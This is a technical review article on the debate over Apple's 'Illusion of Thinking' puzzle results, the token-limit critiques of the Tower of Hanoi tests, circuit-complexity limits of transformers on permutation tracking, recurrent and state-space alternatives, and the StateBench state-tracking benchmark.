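Many readers took Lawsen's rebuttal seriously. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* covered it as a new paper in the debate. Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) reprinted the abstract of a third paper, which added another "illusion" to its title and called the rebuttal compelling. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Lawsen then explained that the rebuttal was a joke full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen describing it as "obvious satire" that readers could not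 tell from real submissions. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used Lawsen's explanation to dismiss the whole rebuttal.

Kellogg points out that some of the problems raised in the joke were real, though, and Apple's team later changed its paper to fix one of them.

### Did the models run out of room?

Claude and the DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens per answer, including their reasoning. Opus and Lawsen estimated that a Hanoi answer for n disks takes about 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)² tokens and concluded that Claude and R1 would run out of tokens beyond seven or eight disks, just where their accuracy collapsed.

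The estimate is wrong because its squared term assumes the model must repeat the whole list after every move, but Apple's prompt asks for a complete list only with each solution the model considers and with the final answer. The arithmetic is also wrong, because the formula gives a limit of six disks for 64,000 tokens, not seven or eight.

A better estimate comes from Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, a set of automatically generated puzzles for language models. They found that one move takes about 12 tokens, which gives these lengths for a single list of moves:

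| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,524 |
| 8 | 255 | 3,060 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 12,276 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 49,140 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 98,292 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 393,204 |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens could write the ten-disk solution twice, once in its reasoning and once in its answer, and use less than half its limit. It could barely write the 12-disk solution once, and it could not fit the 13-disk solution at all. So the objection about token limits is correct for the largest towers in Apple's original experiments, but it does not explain a collapse at eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues removed all towers with more than 12 disks.

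The models' mistakes also came much too early to be explained by a lack of room for output. With ten disks, the first illegal move typically came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves, and with eight disks, after about 40 or 50 of the 255. A model that had only run out of room would have written correct moves until it stopped.

The mistakes were also inconsistent. Claude sometimes got more than 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle but went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the ten-disk puzzle, because the player first has to get ten disks out of the way. A model that applied the rule steadily would write the same opening for both puzzles, with about the same chance of a mistake in each. Chance could account for part of the difference, but the stated size of the puzzle may also have changed how the model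 approached it.

Still, a limit on length could affect a model indirectly. Opus and Lawsen cite a model that described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long". If a model predicts that its answer will be very long, it may work through the moves less carefully, which could cause early mistakes too.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by giving Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asking only for the next few moves, then starting a new request from the position it had reached. They made ten attempts at each size from three disks to ten. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. As in Apple's results, it also reasoned more per request as the puzzle grew and then less at the largest sizes, even though no single answer was long.

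The team also had two copies of the model take turns, each reading the other's latest moves. This worked worse, and the pair began to struggle at four disks. In most attempts they made no illegal moves but kept losing their place in the procedure, going back and forth without getting any closer to the goal.

Even when the puzzle is split into smaller requests, one wrong answer ruins the attempt. The results also depend on what each request contains. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a run that finished a Hanoi puzzle of about a million moves without an error. The model was asked for one move at a time and told the previous move, and each move was chosen by a vote among several answers.

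### Bad luck and small errors

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, weighted by probability. Over thousands of tokens, an unlucky choice becomes quite likely, and some critics blamed this for the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues reran R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with random choices. In Blocks World, it already failed at four blocks, a size at which it had scored 44% with random choices.

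The team concludes that randomness did not cause the collapse and even delayed it slightly. But each number of disks has only one starting position, so at temperature zero a model gives practically the same answer every time and can only score 0% or 100%. With random sampling, R1 solved eight disks in 18% of its attempts, so a single fixed answer from such a model would usually be wrong. The experiment shows that removing randomness does not prevent the collapse, but it does not rule out small errors as a contributing cause, because a model's most probable next token can also be wrong, and the chance of choosing such a token grows with every move.

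Shojaee and colleagues also answer that models collapsed on much shorter puzzles, such as the 11-move River Crossing and the 24-move Checker Jumping, where random choices have few chances to cause an error. Their models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, which requires getting at least 99.3% of the moves right on average. A model that accurate would finish a 24-move puzzle about 85% of the time, so something other than occasional errors must explain the Checker Jumping results.

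The need to search is the most likely cause of the failures on short puzzles. In Checker Jumping, a legal move can leave the checkers blocked several moves later, so the player has to plan ahead. These failures therefore support Apple's claim that models collapse, but they probably differ from the failure on Hanoi.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

With a boat for three people, at most five pairs can cross the river safely. The limit is three pairs with a boat for two, and there is no limit with a boat for four. Apple nevertheless tested models on puzzles with a boat for three and six or more pairs, and marked every answer wrong. Opus and Lawsen were right to object. They also wrote that models had scored zero for correctly recognising that these puzzles have no solution, but they give no example of a model recognising this.

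The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* keeps only the cases with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues explain that the puzzle changes considerably from six pairs on, which understates the problem, since those cases have no solution. The correction does not change the main result, because accuracy had mostly collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran River Crossing with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini had little trouble when the boat held two or four people, and it reliably solved the four-seat version with 100 pairs. It did worst, and used the most tokens, with only four or five pairs and a boat for three.

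With four seats in the boat, the 100-pair puzzle is far easier than it looks. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeatedly, until everyone is across. No actor is ever apart from their agent, so the rules are always satisfied. This takes 197 crossings, and the player only has to track which pairs are still waiting. With three seats, the pairs have to split up, and the player has to search for an order that keeps everyone safe.

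Gemini could write nearly 200 correct steps when they followed a simple repeating pattern, but it failed at Hanoi with 255 moves, so length alone does not predict failure. Gemini's success also shows that Apple's River Crossing results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because this newer model did well with the two-seat boat that Apple's 11-move puzzle used.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple disagree with their critics about why River Crossing was so hard for the earlier models. Opus and Lawsen point out that it requires search, while Hanoi does not. The Apple team replies that the search is tiny at the sizes they tested. Three pairs and a boat have only 128 possible arrangements, many of them unsafe, compared with 6,561 legal positions for eight Hanoi disks. The team suspects that the models had seen few River Crossing solutions in training. Both explanations may be partly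 right. The number of positions matters only if a model has to search through them, and a model that knows the Hanoi rule does not have to.

### Writing a program instead of the moves

Opus and Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, with answers under 5,000 tokens. They give no exact scores and say they ran too few trials for a reliable estimate.

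The result is easy to believe, since the program is a few lines long and a standard exercise. The same program works for any number of disks, and the computer running it does all the tracking, so the result shows only that the models knew the procedure. Apple had already given models the procedure in the prompt, and they still went wrong when they had to carry it out themselves.

Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models run code because they wanted to test the models' own reasoning. They compare this rule to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand. The researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the model alone when products such as ChatGPT come with a code interpreter. Whether a test should allow code depends on its purpose. Someone choosing a system for a job should test it with its tools, but a test with tools cannot show whether the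 model can follow a long procedure in its own text.

In *BeyondBench*, GPT-5 averaged 50% on the ten hardest kinds of task without tools, 67% when it could run code and 72% with all its tools. The Tower of Hanoi is one of the ten, so these averages show how much tools help across the group, not on this puzzle alone.

### Later results

Srivastava and colleagues left out any puzzle whose shortest answer would not fit in a model's output. For a model that can write 32,000 tokens, they stopped at eight disks. They also varied the peg names and starting positions so that a model could not copy out a memorised list of moves. Most of the open models they tested did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more.

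In one seven-disk example, which takes 127 moves, an ordinary model made its first mistake at move 23 and a reasoning model at move 89. Written reasoning let the model get almost four times as far, but it still failed the puzzle. Scores that count only complete solutions don't show this progress.

Utsho and colleagues' nine-puzzle study, published in April 2026, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All six solved the Tower of Hanoi at the first two difficulty levels, and the weaker ones began to fail at the third. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth. The study reports thresholds by level instead of by number of disks, so they cannot be compared directly with Apple's.

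GPT-5 Pro failed at the fourth Hanoi level, which is odd because it had the best overall score and solved logic puzzles up to the sixth level. The study's scoring may help explain this, since it counts an answer as a "collapse" when the model does not produce a complete, readable solution within its token budget, and the budget did not grow with the puzzles. Some of the Hanoi failures could therefore be answers that were cut off or left unfinished, the problem critics raised about Apple's tests. The study also records a single pass or fail for each model at each level, so one unlucky answer could shift a model's collapse threshold.

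On the Rubik's cube, all six models passed the first three levels, and failures began at the fourth. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth. These scores look much better than those of the *CubeBench* agents, which could run code and still solved no cube that needed eight or more moves. But Utsho and colleagues list the scramble itself as the input for the cube task. A model that can read the scramble can undo its moves in reverse order, without searching for a solution or tracking the stickers. The levels also go by the length of the scramble, which can be greater than the fewest moves needed to solve the cube.

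The models had no tools in this study, and the team leaves tests with tools to future work.

### What is left of Apple's finding

The reasoning models of 2025 failed on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, and a shortage of output space does not explain it. But the failure does not support Apple's broader conclusion that the models lack general problem-solving ability for planning tasks. A model that knows the puzzle's rule does not need to plan. The models could turn the rule into a program, but they made mistakes when they had to apply it a few hundred times in a row. River Crossing and Checker Jumping do test search, but a newer model solved most of the River Crossing puzzles it was given.

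The decline in reasoning on harder puzzles also appeared in the rerun with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was not limited to the models Apple tested or to requests for long answers. Nobody has shown whether models stop early because they cannot continue or because they predict that continuing isn't worth the effort. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by requiring a model to write out the position after every move and checking whether it gets further.

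None of these Hanoi tests includes a model released in the second half of 2026. The eight-disk limit applies to 2025 models working without tools. A model that can run code can solve towers of almost any size by writing the same short program.

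## Is the transformer architecture to blame?

The models that failed on the Tower of Hanoi went wrong after a few dozen moves even though they had the rule. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute in a single forward pass, while a task can have any number of steps. This limit is one explanation for the errors, but a model avoids it by writing down each intermediate state.

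### What one pass can compute

Theorists study what a fixed number of layers can compute by using circuits, which are networks of logic gates arranged in layers. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which switch on when more than half of their inputs are on. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that such a circuit can reproduce one forward pass of any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

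A fixed number of layers can be enough to track state over a long sequence. Every gate can read the whole input at once, and majority gates can count, so a few layers can determine whether a light switch is on after a million flips. The fixed number of layers is a limitation only when a list of operations has no shortcut like counting.

He and colleagues measured how far small transformers get on a list without one. They used A₅, the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and trained the networks to give the running product at every position without writing anything in between. Networks with two layers stayed correct for about the first 8 operations, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight layers for about 110. If each added layer doubled the span, as in the trees of chunks that transformers can learn, going from four layers to eight should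 have multiplied it by 16, and it grew less than fourfold. (The longest lists had 128 operations, which may have held the last figure down.)

### Why five objects are harder than four

In the word problem, mathematicians call the net effect of a list of operations its product. For some groups, a shortcut finds the product of a list of any length.

Each of the six rearrangements of three letters is a rotation, which moves every letter zero, one or two places along the row and wraps around, sometimes followed by a flip, which swaps the last two letters. Flipping ABC and then rotating it one place to the right gives BAC, and so does rotating it one place to the left and then flipping it. In general, a flip followed by a rotation is the same as the opposite rotation followed by a flip, so every flip in a list of operations can be moved to the end. The result can then be found by counting the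 flips before each rotation, reversing the rotation if the count is odd, adding up all the rotations, and finishing with one flip if the total number of flips is odd. This takes two rounds of counting, however long the list is.

Mathematicians call a group solvable when a fixed number of such rounds is enough. Permutations of four objects need three rounds, but no number of rounds is enough for permutations of five or more.

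What goes wrong is that the order of operations matters. For example, one operation might rotate the letters in positions 1 to 3 of a row one place to the right, and a second might do the same in positions 3 to 5. Starting from ABCDE, the first operation gives CABDE and the second gives CAEBD. Undoing the first then gives AECBD, and undoing the second gives AEBDC. If order made no difference, the row would be back to ABCDE, but B, C and E have changed places.

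That leftover is also a rotation of three letters, so the same four-part trick can be repeated on the leftovers indefinitely. With only four letters, any two different groups of three share two positions, and the leftover swaps two pairs of letters. These double swaps commute with each other, so the next round cancels everything.

Because a leftover remains at every level of nesting, a list of permutations can encode logical statements. Suppose the list contains the first rotation and its reverse only if a statement P is true, and the second rotation and its reverse only if a statement Q is true. The row ends as ABCDE unless both statements are true, in which case B, C and E have moved. The final row therefore shows whether "P and Q" is true. The leftover can then serve as a single rotation in a longer statement, with each level of nesting multiplying the number of operations by four.

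In the 1980s, David Barrington used an argument of this kind to prove that the word problem of every finite non-solvable group is NC¹-complete, a result that Merrill and colleagues apply to language models. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds only a few layers. A problem is complete for the class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it. A network that could follow swaps of five objects over sequences of any length could therefore also evaluate any logical formula.

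The Rubik's cube is one of the hard cases. A well-known sequence for the last layer cycles three edge pieces and returns every other piece to its place. A player can cycle any three of the twelve edges by first turning them into those three places, then applying the sequence and reversing the first turns. Two such cycles that share one edge behave like the two rotations of letters above, and their leftover is another three-edge cycle, so the cube's group is non-solvable. Every element of the group can be written as at most 26 quarter turns, so following a long list of turns is as hard as following swaps of five objects.

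### An assumption that nobody has proved

All of this shows that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, transformers cannot solve the word problem for five objects in one pass at every length. Nobody has proved that they differ. Merrill and colleagues point out that no polynomial-time problem is known to lie outside TC⁰. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls the separation widely believed and a fundamental open problem, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, from November 2026, still lists it as an assumption.

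On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials require (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). That result does not settle how many layers of logic gates composing a list of permutations requires. According to the same post, the two companies had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time, which lowered Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. Expert belief in a conjecture is still good evidence for it, but weaker evidence than it seemed a year ago.

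Even if the assumption holds, the theorem is about all lengths together. For any particular length, a transformer with enough layers can solve the problem by combining operations in pairs, and large models have dozens of layers. The theory therefore doesn't predict the length at which a given commercial model should start to fail. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview, describes linking such worst-case results to real trained models as the field's central challenge.

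But for long enough random lists from A₅, the assumption implies that no method that runs a transformer a constant number of times can do noticeably better than guessing one of the 60 answers. This holds however the model was trained, whether it answers at once or writes the same few words before every answer.

### Writing the state down

A model that writes out each intermediate state only has to make one update at a time. For five objects there are 120 states and at most 120 operations, so a table of 14,400 entries covers every case. The work per token doesn't grow with the number of operations, except that the model must find its place in a longer text.

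Two papers from 2024 generalized this. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Zhiyuan Li and co-authors proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided the transformer first writes on the order of T tokens. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers whose written reasoning can grow polynomially with input length can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Tracking a cube or a list of swaps is among the easiest of these. Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

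In 2025 Alireza Amiri and co-authors proved lower bounds on the number of steps a transformer must write if it uses "hard" attention, a simplified form in which each token reads only the earlier tokens that match best, instead of a weighted mix of all of them. For the light-switch problem, the number of written steps has to grow in proportion to the number of flips. Ordinary attention can count, so this bound does not transfer directly to commercial models. Amiri and colleagues also prove a looser result that covers ordinary attention. When a chain of thought lets a model solve a task that it could not solve in one pass, the tokens in the chain must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input. No training method can therefore compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens. Padding the text with filler does not help either, because filler gives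 each layer more to read but adds no step that depends on an earlier one.

He et al. also trained small networks to write only some of the running products, such as every second or every fourth. These networks did no better than guessing, and only those that wrote every product solved the task. The limit on how much a network can compute in one pass cannot explain this, because their four-layer networks could follow about 30 operations without writing anything when they received the right answer at every position in training. The networks could therefore have multiplied a few elements between written steps, but training did not teach them to do it.

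The same gap appears in a much larger model. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, the A₅ problem in words. Each of the 60 elements became the orientation of an object. For every rotation in the list, the prompt stated which orientation it produces from each of the 60, so the model only had to look up one entry per step. With written reasoning, it was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight, and on longer lists no Qwen3 model scored above 7.5%. A four-layer transformer trained from scratch on the same group, without the words, scored 100% at 128 operations. Both are transformers, so the difference must come from training, the wording of the task or how Qwen3 used its written reasoning.

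What the model writes down also matters. In the Apple study's answer format for the Tower of Hanoi, each move lists a disk and two pegs, so a model can find a disk with one lookup of the last move that mentions it. A list of cube turns helps much less, because "front, right, up" does not show which stickers moved. A model that writes only the turns must work out the whole position in one pass, so the one-pass limit applies as if it had written nothing. Only a model that writes out the stickers after every turn gets the benefit shown in the 2024 proofs.

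### Pairs, parity and guessing

When a transformer must answer without writing out intermediate steps, Li and colleagues found that it uses one of two methods, both of which combine neighbouring operations in a tree. For example, the row ABCDE might go through eight swaps, in this order, of positions 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 2 and 3, 1 and 5, and 3 and 4. Applied one at a time, they turn the row into BACDE, BCADE, BCAED, CBAED, CBEAD, CEBAD, DEBAC and DEABC.

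The tree reaches the same answer in three layers. Each entry below shows what a chunk of the list, taken alone, would do to ABCDE:

| Layer | Chunks and their effects |
|---|---|
| 1 | swaps 1–2: BCADE; swaps 3–4: BACED; swaps 5–6: ADBCE; swaps 7–8: EBDCA |
| 2 | swaps 1–4: CBAED; swaps 5–8: EDCBA |
| 3 | swaps 1–8: DEABC |

The last four swaps reverse the row, so the final layer only has to reverse CBAED. The position that gives the answer holds the effects of longer and longer chunks of swaps, each ending at the last swap. It never holds the row as it stood after five or six swaps.

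To test whether networks work this way, Li and colleagues changed the first operation in a list, which changes the answer. They then copied activations from the original run into the altered one, at one layer and over a stretch of positions at the start of the list. If this restored the original answer, the copied activations must have carried the information about the first operation. In a tree, the stretch that has to be copied doubles with every layer, and that is what they saw. If the network had simulated the swaps one by one, the stretch would have grown linearly with depth.

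The second method adds a shortcut. Every permutation is even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to make it. The product of a list is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd permutations, and a network can count those in a fixed number of layers, however long the list. In the example, eight swaps make an even permutation, which rules out 60 of the 120 rows and leaves the tree to choose among the other 60.

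Which method a network learns depends largely on chance, but Li and colleagues could steer it by first training the network on a related task that rewarded or discouraged attention to parity. The method matters on long lists, because networks that rely on parity seem to combine the rest of the information unreliably. The tree of steps they use to combine it is brittle and may partly be a set of memorised cases.

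Beyond a certain length the tree runs out of layers, and what remains is the counting. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained four-layer transformers to give the running product at each position of lists of 100 operations. The networks were accurate for a short stretch and then settled at a steady level that depended on the group. At that stage they still knew which class the answer belonged to, where the class consists of everything that one can learn about the product while ignoring the order of the operations. (Mathematicians call the group of these classes the abelianization.) Within the class they guessed:

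| Group | Elements | Elements per class | Expected from guessing within the class | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations of 3 objects | 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| Even permutations of 4 objects | 12 | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Permutations of 4 objects | 24 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| Permutations of 5 objects | 120 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The measured column counts only cases in which the class was right. A₅ has only one class, which contains all 60 elements, and the networks did no better than chance. Shuffling the earlier operations barely changed the networks' predictions past the accurate stretch, as one would expect if they had stopped using the order. Zhang and Li also proved that a model that ignores order cannot beat guessing within the class on long random lists. On the cube, such a model can tell only whether the number of quarter turns is odd or even, which leaves half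 of all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions possible.

A model can score above chance by tracking only part of the state. One that gets 8% right on permutations of four objects, twice the 4% expected from blind guessing, may be tracking only whether the permutation is odd or even.

The theory also has trouble explaining these failures, because the first three groups in the table are solvable. In theory, a transformer can handle them at every length, but these networks did not. Five million training updates on permutations of four objects extended accuracy to only nine operations. He and colleagues saw the same failure with a solvable group of 60 elements. At 128 operations, networks that did not write out their steps tracked the commutative part of the answer and guessed the rest, which gave an accuracy of one quarter. They conclude that a solution exists but training fails to find it.

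The networks may also have been too small. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that idealised transformers can solve the word problem of every solvable group, but its construction uses eight layers for each round of counting modulo a prime. Permutations of four objects need four such rounds, or 32 layers, and the networks in these experiments had four layers. A shorter construction may exist. Until someone trains transformers of 32 layers or more on these groups, it will be unclear whether the networks failed because of their training or because they had too few layers.

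Transformers did better than counting in five of the 21 runs that Zhang and Li checked for this, tracking a finer set of classes that depends on the order of the moves. One of them, on permutations of four objects, narrowed the answer to four possibilities, where counting leaves twelve. It did so for about 20 operations before declining.

### Networks that update a state at every token

Recurrent neural networks, or RNNs, are older than transformers. They keep a fixed-size block of numbers as memory and compute a new memory from the old one and the current token, so a list of a thousand operations gets a thousand consecutive updates. Merrill and colleagues found that a single recurrent layer learns to compose permutations, a task that transformers with a fixed number of layers do not learn. RNNs are slower to train because each update has to wait for the one before, while a transformer can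 process every position of a text at the same time. This is a main reason transformers replaced them.

Recurrent networks also learn differently. Zhang and Li trained two kinds, LSTM and GRU, on permutations of five objects. During training, one LSTM narrowed the answer to 24 arrangements, then 6, then 2, and then got it exactly right. If only one object's place is known, 24 arrangements remain, so the network had in effect learned to follow one object. This suits a network with a running memory, which stores the object's current place and needs only the next swap to update it. Following one object doesn't work in a tree, because the second half of a list can't be summarised by where it sends one object, which could enter that half at any of the five places. Every partial solution that Zhang and Li found in ordinary transformers was of a kind that still works when chunks are combined.

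State-space models such as S4 and Mamba are designed to combine both advantages. They update a memory at every token, but the update is linear, so the computer can regroup the calculations and do them in parallel. Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that the standard versions fall within TC⁰, just like transformers. In these models, each update multiplies every number in memory by its own factor and adds something from the new token. Multiplying by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 3 and then by 2, so the multiplications cannot record the order of operations.

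The remedy is an update that mixes the numbers in memory, and a reflection is enough. It replaces the memory h with h − 2k(k·h), where k is a vector of length one and k·h measures how far h points along k. With five numbers in memory and k = (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, the reflection swaps the first two numbers and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying two reflections in the opposite order generally gives a different result.

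An update needs the factor 2 to flip the memory along the direction k. A version of a network called Gated DeltaNet restricts the factor to between 0 and 1, so an update can shrink the memory along k but cannot flip it. When the factor may go up to 2, the network can in theory track every finite state, as Merrill and co-authors showed in 2026. With the restriction, it can handle every task in which updates only overwrite values, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that it can also handle the light switch by exploiting rounding in its numbers.

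In September 2026, Fujii and Yamakita, in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026), added a reflection to Mamba-3, a recent state-space model. They trained networks on lists of up to 64 elements and scored the final answer. The swaps exchange neighbours among five objects:

| Network | Sum modulo 5, 64 numbers | 64 swaps | 128 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
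| Mamba-3, one block | 99.93% | 0.78% | 0.91% |
| Mamba-3, four blocks | 100.00% | 52.86% | 2.28% |
| Mamba-3 with a reflection, one block | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.61% |
| DeltaProduct, four reflections per token | 99.48% | 100.00% | 99.87% |
| Gated DeltaNet, factor up to 2 | 84.44% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Input-dependent S4 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

One block of standard Mamba-3 learned the sum, where order does not matter, but did no better than guessing on the swaps. Extra blocks helped at the training length but hardly at all at twice that length. Gated DeltaNet was perfect on the swaps but made mistakes on the sum, which is easier for people, so the networks do not form a simple ranking. All the reflecting networks are small and were trained on this one task. When Fujii and Yamakita tested lists of up to 2,048 swaps, their network's accuracy fell after about twice the training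 length. The Gated DeltaNets trained on StateBench's swaps stayed accurate for longer, to roughly ten times their training length.

A different approach is to repeat the network's layers until the result stops changing. In *Implicit Language Models are RNNs* (Schöne, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary Mamba2 needed at least 16 layers to compose 32 permutations of five objects and failed on longer sequences. The repeating version, trained on the same length, could handle up to 128 permutations by repeating its layers more times. Eight repetitions in training were enough to learn a task of 256 tokens, whereas a classical RNN would need 256 sequential updates. The method is not limited to toy tasks, since the team also used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

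Repeating a transformer's layers more times does not guarantee success. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) compares fixed transformers with a looped one, which repeats its layers once for every eight symbols. None of them got more than 14.4% of lists of 40 permutations exactly right, although training included lists of that length. Looping once per symbol gave the network enough consecutive steps for the task, but it still made mistakes. An LSTM in the same comparison drifted further from the right answer as the lists grew.

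Recurrent networks also have a weakness. Their memory has a fixed size, so they cannot look back at the input as transformers can. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that transformers learned running totals far more easily when they wrote them after the whole list, while recurrent networks did better when each total came directly after its number. In that format, recurrent networks learned from few examples, and practice on one length helped with other lengths. Transformers shared almost nothing between lengths and seemed to learn each one separately. When the totals came after the whole list, recurrent networks had to recall the list from memory and failed on longer lists, while transformers could look up each number again. This is a reason to build hybrid networks that alternate recurrent layers with attention. Attention does not add to the finite states that a full Gated DeltaNet can track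 in theory, but it lets the network reread the input.

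## Which kinds of updates can models follow over long inputs?

The small networks that learned to follow swaps were trained almost entirely on them. Commercial models learn from ordinary text and code, where many updates are simpler than swaps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduces StateBench, a set of problems that separates four kinds of update. The model gets the full list of updates and reports the final values, so it never has to work out which moves to make.

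Four commercial models from September 2026 did well when each update replaced an old value with a new one. When the updates were additions or swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

### Four versions of one problem

At StateBench's easiest level, a program sets a variable once, as in `x = 4`. At the second, it overwrites old values, so a later `x = 2` may replace `x = 4`. At the third, a variable's new value depends on its old one, as in `x = x + 5`. At the fourth, a variable takes its value from another, as in `x = y`. Three such copies, `t = x`, `x = y` and `y = t`, swap the values of `x` and `y`.

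To compare the levels fairly, the researchers start with a list that mixes swaps and overwrites, and derive the other three versions from it. The small example below is made up but follows the same plan. It starts with a = 4, b = 9 and t = 0, swaps a and b, sets a to 7, and swaps a and b again.

| Update | Set once | Overwritten | Updated from itself | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `t = 0` | `t = 4` | `t = t + 4` | `t = a` |
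| 2 | `a = 4` | `a = 9` | `a = a + 5` | `a = b` |
| 3 | `b = 9` | `b = 4` | `b = b - 5` | `b = t` |
| 4 | `a = 4` | `a = 7` | `a = 7` | `a = 7` |
| 5 | `t = 0` | `t = 7` | `t = t + 3` | `t = a` |
| 6 | `a = 4` | `a = 4` | `a = a - 3` | `a = b` |
| 7 | `b = 9` | `b = 7` | `b = b + 3` | `b = t` |
| Final values | a = 4, b = 9, t = 0 | a = 4, b = 7, t = 7 | a = 4, b = 7, t = 7 | a = 4, b = 7, t = 7 |

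All four versions have the same variables and the same number of updates, and they change the variables in the same order. The three harder versions even end with the same values. (StateBench does its additions modulo a maximum value, like hours on a clock, so that the numbers stay in range.)

The first two levels are lookup tasks. In the set-once version, every update repeats the variable's starting value, so any mention of the variable gives the answer. In the overwritten version, only the last mention does. Only the third and fourth levels require computing a result from a series of updates.

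The problems have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables plus the spare one. They contain from about 8 to 64,000 updates, and the longest are nearly a million tokens. Since a swap takes three updates, 64,000 updates contain at most about 21,000 swaps.

### How many of the updates matter?

A problem's sensitivity is the share of its updates that could change the final answer if altered. In the overwritten version above, only the last three of the seven updates matter, because each variable's final value comes from its last assignment. In the swapped version, six of the seven matter. Update 2 doesn't, because it sets a to 9 and update 4 replaces that value before any other update uses it.

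The gap widens as lists grow. With 16 variables and a spare, at most 17 updates in a list of overwrites can matter, even if there are 64,000. In a list of swaps or additions, the share that matters doesn't shrink with length. StateBench's median sensitivity is 0.08 at each of the first two levels, compared with 0.76 for variables updated from themselves and 0.75 for swaps.

This is why skipping one random update in a long list usually does no harm if the updates are overwrites, but usually spoils the answer if they are swaps. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin also found in 2024 that transformers have trouble learning functions with high sensitivity. Within StateBench's swap level, problems with higher sensitivity were harder even for models that had learned the task. Training models on the least sensitive problems first barely helped, with only one kind of transformer improving slightly.

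The third and fourth levels have almost the same sensitivity, so sensitivity can't explain any difference between them. The levels differ because order matters for swaps but not for a run of additions. A swap also makes variables depend on each other, so the reader has to track several at once.

To find out whether real programs are sensitive, the researchers measured samples from CruxEval, a collection of Python functions paired with inputs and correct outputs. They traced each function's execution on its given input and wrote out every loop as a list of steps. The sensitivities clustered near zero and near one, with fewer in between.

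The team takes this as a sign that the harder kinds of tracking matter for understanding code. The evidence is suggestive but weak, because the mathematical link between high sensitivity and the harder levels concerns what happens as lists grow without limit. CruxEval's functions are short, so most steps matter anyway. Even the overwritten example above has a sensitivity of 3/7, about five times StateBench's median for that level. A better test would count how often real programs update a variable from itself or swap values, and over how many steps.

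### Small models trained only on this task

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on StateBench problems of 8 to 256 updates, then tested them on lists of up to 64,000 updates, 250 times as long as the longest in training. They compared six designs: two transformers, two versions of the recurrent Gated DeltaNet, and two hybrids that combine attention with recurrent layers.

Both transformers learned the first two levels well at the training lengths. One had no built-in information about each token's position, and its accuracy dropped as soon as lists grew beyond 256 updates. The other used a common method of encoding position and stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. Neither fully learned the swaps, even at the training lengths.

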